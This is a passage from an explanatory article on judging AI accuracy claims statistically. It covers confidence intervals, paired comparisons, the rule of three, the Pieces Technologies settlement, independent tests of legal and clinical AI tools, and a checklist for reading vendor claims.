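Each interval gives the true rates compatible with the measured score. For RIGGS, the true rate is the share it would get right over a very large number of similar questions. If that rate is *P* and a test has *n* questions, about 95% of tests will give a score within 1.96 standard errors of *P*, where one standard error is √(*P*(1−*P*)/*n*). The interval consists of every *P* that is close enough to the measured score *p* by this rule. Solving for *P* gives the Wilson formula, with *z* = 1.96:

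$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For RIGGS, *p* is 0.675 and *n* is 40, so the limits are (0.723 ± 0.153)/1.096, or 52% and 80%. A common shortcut uses the measured score instead of *P* in the standard error, but it is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If an assistant got all 40 questions right, the shortcut would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson formula would give 91% to 100%.

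Collide hopes that RIGGS will soon reach 75% to 80%. A score of 75% is well inside the interval, so 30 right answers on another 40 questions would not show that RIGGS had improved. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions. Collide would need about 940 questions to measure a score like RIGGS's current one to within 3 percentage points.

The 4% for GPT-5.1 can't be a simple share of 40 questions, because one right answer is 2.5% and two are 5%. It is also hard to believe, because the research group Epoch AI lists GPT-5.1 at 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 87% for Grok 4 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the exam questions had four options, random guessing would get two or fewer right only about once in 1,000 attempts. The article may have misprinted 40%, which is exactly 16 questions, or Collide's software may have failed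 to read the model's answers.

Collin McLelland, a co-founder of Collide, told Energy Capital that RIGGS's score is evidence that it understands petroleum engineering as an engineer does. His statement doesn't settle the doubts about the odd figure or the ranking. A list of which questions each model got right would settle the figure and allow a proper test of the ranking.

### Comparing systems question by question

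The intervals for RIGGS and Grok 4 overlap heavily, but checking for overlap is a poor way to compare two systems that answered the same questions. Part of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions were in the test. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so the difference between them usually varies less than it would if the systems had answered different questions.

A paired comparison uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the two systems were equally good, each of these questions would be a coin toss. RIGGS got two more right than Grok, so it must have won these questions by 2–0, 3–1 or some other split up to 15–13. The best case for RIGGS is 2–0, but if the systems were equally good, one or the other would win both questions half the time. Whatever the split was, the result is almost no evidence that RIGGS is better.

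RIGGS answered six more questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among questions that only one of them got right, chance would produce a 6–0 split, in either direction, about 3% of the time, and a split at least as lopsided as 7–1 about 7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the lead is statistically significant only if Claude got no question right that RIGGS missed.

Paired comparison helps much more in a larger test. Suppose two assistants, A and B, answer the same 400 questions and get the same percentages as RIGGS and Grok:

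| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 240 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 120 |

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference for both methods:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}\qquad SE_{\text{paired}}=\frac{SD_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *SD<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the difference on each question, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. With the unpaired method, A's lead is 5 points, plus or minus 6.6, so A could be the worse assistant. With the paired method, the margin of error falls to 3.1 points, so A is probably better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, testers would need about 1,400 questions with the unpaired method and about 300 with the paired one, if the assistants disagree as often as they do here.

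Miller recommended this kind of analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and noted that most question-and-answer tests of language models still had no error bars. Rankings of many models need a further correction because they involve many comparisons. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still find a "significant" difference in about two pairs. Chandrahas corrected for this in *evalci* (2026), which reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

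### Repeated runs are not new questions

Asking the same questions repeatedly gives a better estimate of how a system does on those questions, as EPRI's three runs per model did for its power-industry benchmark, but adds no information about how it would do on new questions. If Collide had asked RIGGS each of its 40 questions ten times, using 400 as the sample size in the Wilson formula would wrongly shrink the margin from 14 points to 5.

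In Deutsch and Oca's physics test, GPT-5.1 gave 2,600 answers to 26 questions on electricity and magnetism, answering each question repeatedly. Mistakenly treating every answer as a separate question gives a margin of error of 2 points. GPT-5.1 got half of the questions either right every time or wrong every time, so its score depended mostly on which questions were in the set. Treating the 26 questions as the sample gives a margin of at least 15 points.

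Reworded versions of a question cause the same problem. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their rewordings, when estimating uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. At that error rate, a published margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5.

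Even different questions can be related. Lu (2026), in *UpstreamBench*, describes a petroleum benchmark of 7,440 questions, with 20 from each of 372 technical books. If every question were independent, a score of 67.5% would have a margin of only 1.1 points. But a model that knows little about a book's subject will probably miss several of its questions. If *m* questions come from each book and the correlation between results on the same book is *ρ*, the sample is worth

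$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.1, the 7,440 questions are worth about 2,600 and the margin grows to 1.8 points. That is still far more precise than a 40-question test, though precision doesn't help if the reference answers are wrong.

### What a test with no errors shows

Safety claims are often about errors so rare that a test may not find any. If the true error rate is *P*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1−*P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

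$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 cases still allows a true error rate of up to about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. For very small samples, the exact formula is more accurate. In the study of clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 made no major omissions in 25 notes when given the best instructions tested, which is compatible with a major omission in as many as 11% of notes.

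To show that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers therefore need about 300,000 cases without an error. If they find one error, they need about 470,000 cases, and if they find two, about 630,000.

This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a third, as the doctors in Biro's study of drafted messages did, the true error rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000 even if they find no errors in 300,000 cases. They would need to check 900,000 cases without finding an error to support the original claim.

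### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A September 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the company. According to the release, at least four major Texas hospitals were using the product, and the investigation found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". The release doesn't name the language model behind the product or give a different error rate.

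Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty to test. But checking 300,000 of them at five minutes each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. An automated check could be faster, but Pieces would then have to show how many severe errors that check misses.

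The number of severe errors the advertised limit allows also depends on the unit. In 5.4 million summaries, it allows up to 54 if the rate is per summary, but about 1,080 if the rate is per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences.

The settlement addresses this kind of ambiguity directly. Its terms, as described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), require Pieces to:

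- define any accuracy figure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor whose findings support the claim
- make no false or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, testing or monitoring
- tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and about misuses that could cause harm
- document the data and models used to train its products, and their intended uses.

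A hospital given the definitions and methods could check the arithmetic itself, but under the auditor option it would have to rely on someone else's judgement. These duties end in 2029, according to Rangel (2024) in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*.

Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its figure. It told The HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only its reporting of hallucination rates, and that there was no evidence of danger to the public (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). The settlement carries no financial penalty, and after one year Pieces can ask the state to end it. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces argued that the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries,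 and said it had spent years developing its own.

Without a common scale, a published definition matters more, because almost any product could look safe if "severe" were defined narrowly enough. Neither the settlement nor the press release shows the true rate. A buyer should treat the figure as unproven rather than false.

### Independent tests of vendors' claims

The best example of outsiders testing a vendor's claim comes from legal research. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked the two companies' retrieval-based assistants 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look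 bad.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over one in six, but gave an incomplete answer or refused to answer more than 60% of the time.

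With 202 questions, the confidence intervals for the two main tools' hallucination rates are about 12–23% and 27–40%. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even 12% is far from "hallucination-free". LexisNexis's claim may be true in a narrow sense, since its tool does link to real documents. But in one trial question outside the main test, the tool's answer relied on an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled two years earlier. An engineer who cited a superseded edition of a standard would make the same mistake.

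The rates do not estimate how often a practising lawyer would get a bad answer, because about a tenth of the questions contained a deliberate false premise and more than a third concerned differences between courts or changes in the law. The first version of the study also drew criticism for testing Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main product. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called this a comparison of apples to oranges. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the main product three times. It granted access after publication, and the main product then had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

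Accuracy claims can have consequences for users. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a case in which a US court fined a lawyer $3,500. The lawyer told the court that they had relied on LexisNexis's assurance about citations. LexisNexis later spoke of reducing hallucinations.

In a newer independent test, the government of Ontario had evaluators try 20 vendors' AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations, before approving them for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised the evaluation as inadequate. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, each product wrote notes on just two simulated visits. Nine products invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed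 key details. The versions tested date from 2025 or earlier, and these accounts don't name the underlying models.

Testing a product on two visits can reveal that it invents information, but can't establish that it is reliable. If all 20 products were equally prone to invention, nine failures would suggest that they invented something in about a quarter of visits. Yet a product that invented nothing in two visits could still, at 95% confidence, do so in up to 78% of visits. The procurement rules made the problem worse by giving accuracy little weight. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that note accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum pass mark, according to Canadian HR Reporter's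 *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

No comparable outside test of an engineering vendor's accuracy claim seems to exist, so buyers have to rely on studies like UpCodes' (2025) test of its own building-code assistant. In October 2025, the company asked UpCodes Copilot, ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot 43 questions. UpCodes Copilot draws on a library of adopted codes, but the company doesn't specify whether the other three could search the web. UpCodes Copilot scored 93%, an average of 57 points ahead of the others.

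The main problem is that the expert who marked the answers knew which tool had written each one, which UpCodes presents as a strength. Partly correct answers got half a point, so the marker's expectations could have affected the score. The small sample matters less. If each answer were simply right or wrong, the interval for 93% would be about 81% to 98%, and the other scores are far below that. However, three of the ten listed categories had only two questions each, too few to support a claim about every category.

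On its product page, UpCodes calls the study "independent" and describes its assistant as "57% more accurate". The second claim understates the result, because going from 36% to 93% is an increase of 57 percentage points, or 158%. A reader cannot tell from the phrase which comparison the company made.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reason that firms can't audit their own accounts. That is a good reason to look for outside tests, although the paper is also promoting its own method for them. An independent test can still be inadequate, as Ontario's two-visit test shows, and outsiders can check a vendor's own test if the vendor publishes the questions, answers and marks.

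### What a sound validation contains

Test cases should come from the work the assistant will do and include enough dangerous situations. Suppose a drilling company tests an assistant on 500 real questions, of which 20 concern gas entering a well. Even if the assistant gets all 20 right, its true error rate on such questions could be as high as 14%. The company would need to add more of these questions and report their results separately, because a combined score would hide this uncertainty.

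The testers should also fix the questions, the scoring rule and any rules for excluding cases before they see the results. Otherwise they can make an assistant look better without falsifying anything. If an assistant's true accuracy is 60% and a company tries five sets of 40 questions, the best score will be about 69% on average. There is no evidence that Collide did this, but anyone who bases a claim on "a 40-question subset" should explain who chose the subset and when.

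Graders should not know which system wrote an answer or what another grader decided. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth grader mark 48 answers without seeing the original labels, using only the written criteria. The two sets of labels agreed on 85.4%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

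Their value of 0.77 shows that the criteria were clear enough for someone else to apply, though all the graders could still have shared a bias.

Where experts disagree, the testers should report the split as well as the majority verdict. In *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (2026), 19 engineers judged whether written requirements were good enough. On three of them, 16, 14 and 13 engineers found problems, so the verdict was "not good" each time. A model that gave the majority verdict on all three would have matched only 75% of the individual judgements. Its other 25% would look like errors if the testers reported a single accuracy figure. (The study tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, all very old models by December 2026.)

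Severe errors need their own count and interval, because a test large enough to measure the overall error rate fairly well can leave the severe error rate much less certain. If an assistant makes 20 errors in 400 cases and two are severe, its overall error rate is between 3.3% and 7.6%, but its severe error rate could be anywhere from 0.14% to 1.8%, a 13-fold range.

A validation also applies only to the version tested. LexisNexis released a second generation of its assistant soon after Magesh and colleagues finished testing the first, so their 17% figure may not apply to the newer one. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) calls for regular evaluation of Ontario's scribes because accuracy can change as vendors update their products. A new model, new instructions, a different search tool or a revised document collection can each change the error rate.

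Retesting on the same private questions allows a paired comparison of the old and new versions. *A Calibrated Instrument* suggests three safeguards. The testers first compare the old version with itself to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. They also include a version with a known fault to confirm that the test can detect one. And they decide in advance how large a change they would accept.

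Without that last step, a team may mistake "no significant difference" for proof that the new version is as good as the old one. A 40-question test could easily miss a 10-point drop. To rule out a change of more than 2 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy has to lie within 2 points of zero. If the two versions disagree on 5% of questions and have the same overall score, that takes about 480 questions, and more if one scores slightly higher.

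### A checklist for reading a claim

1. What did the testers count as one case and one error, and how many separate cases did they use?
2. Do the cases resemble your own work, with enough of the dangerous kind?
3. What is the 95% confidence interval? If the test found no errors in *n* cases, could you accept a rate of 3/*n*?
4. Did rival systems get the same questions and tools, and did the testers compare them question by question?
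5. Did the testers fix the questions and scoring rule before seeing any results?
6. Who marked the answers, did they know which system wrote each one, and how often did they disagree?
7. How many errors were severe, and how many questions did the assistant refuse?
8. Which version did they test, when and with which tools, and what has changed since?
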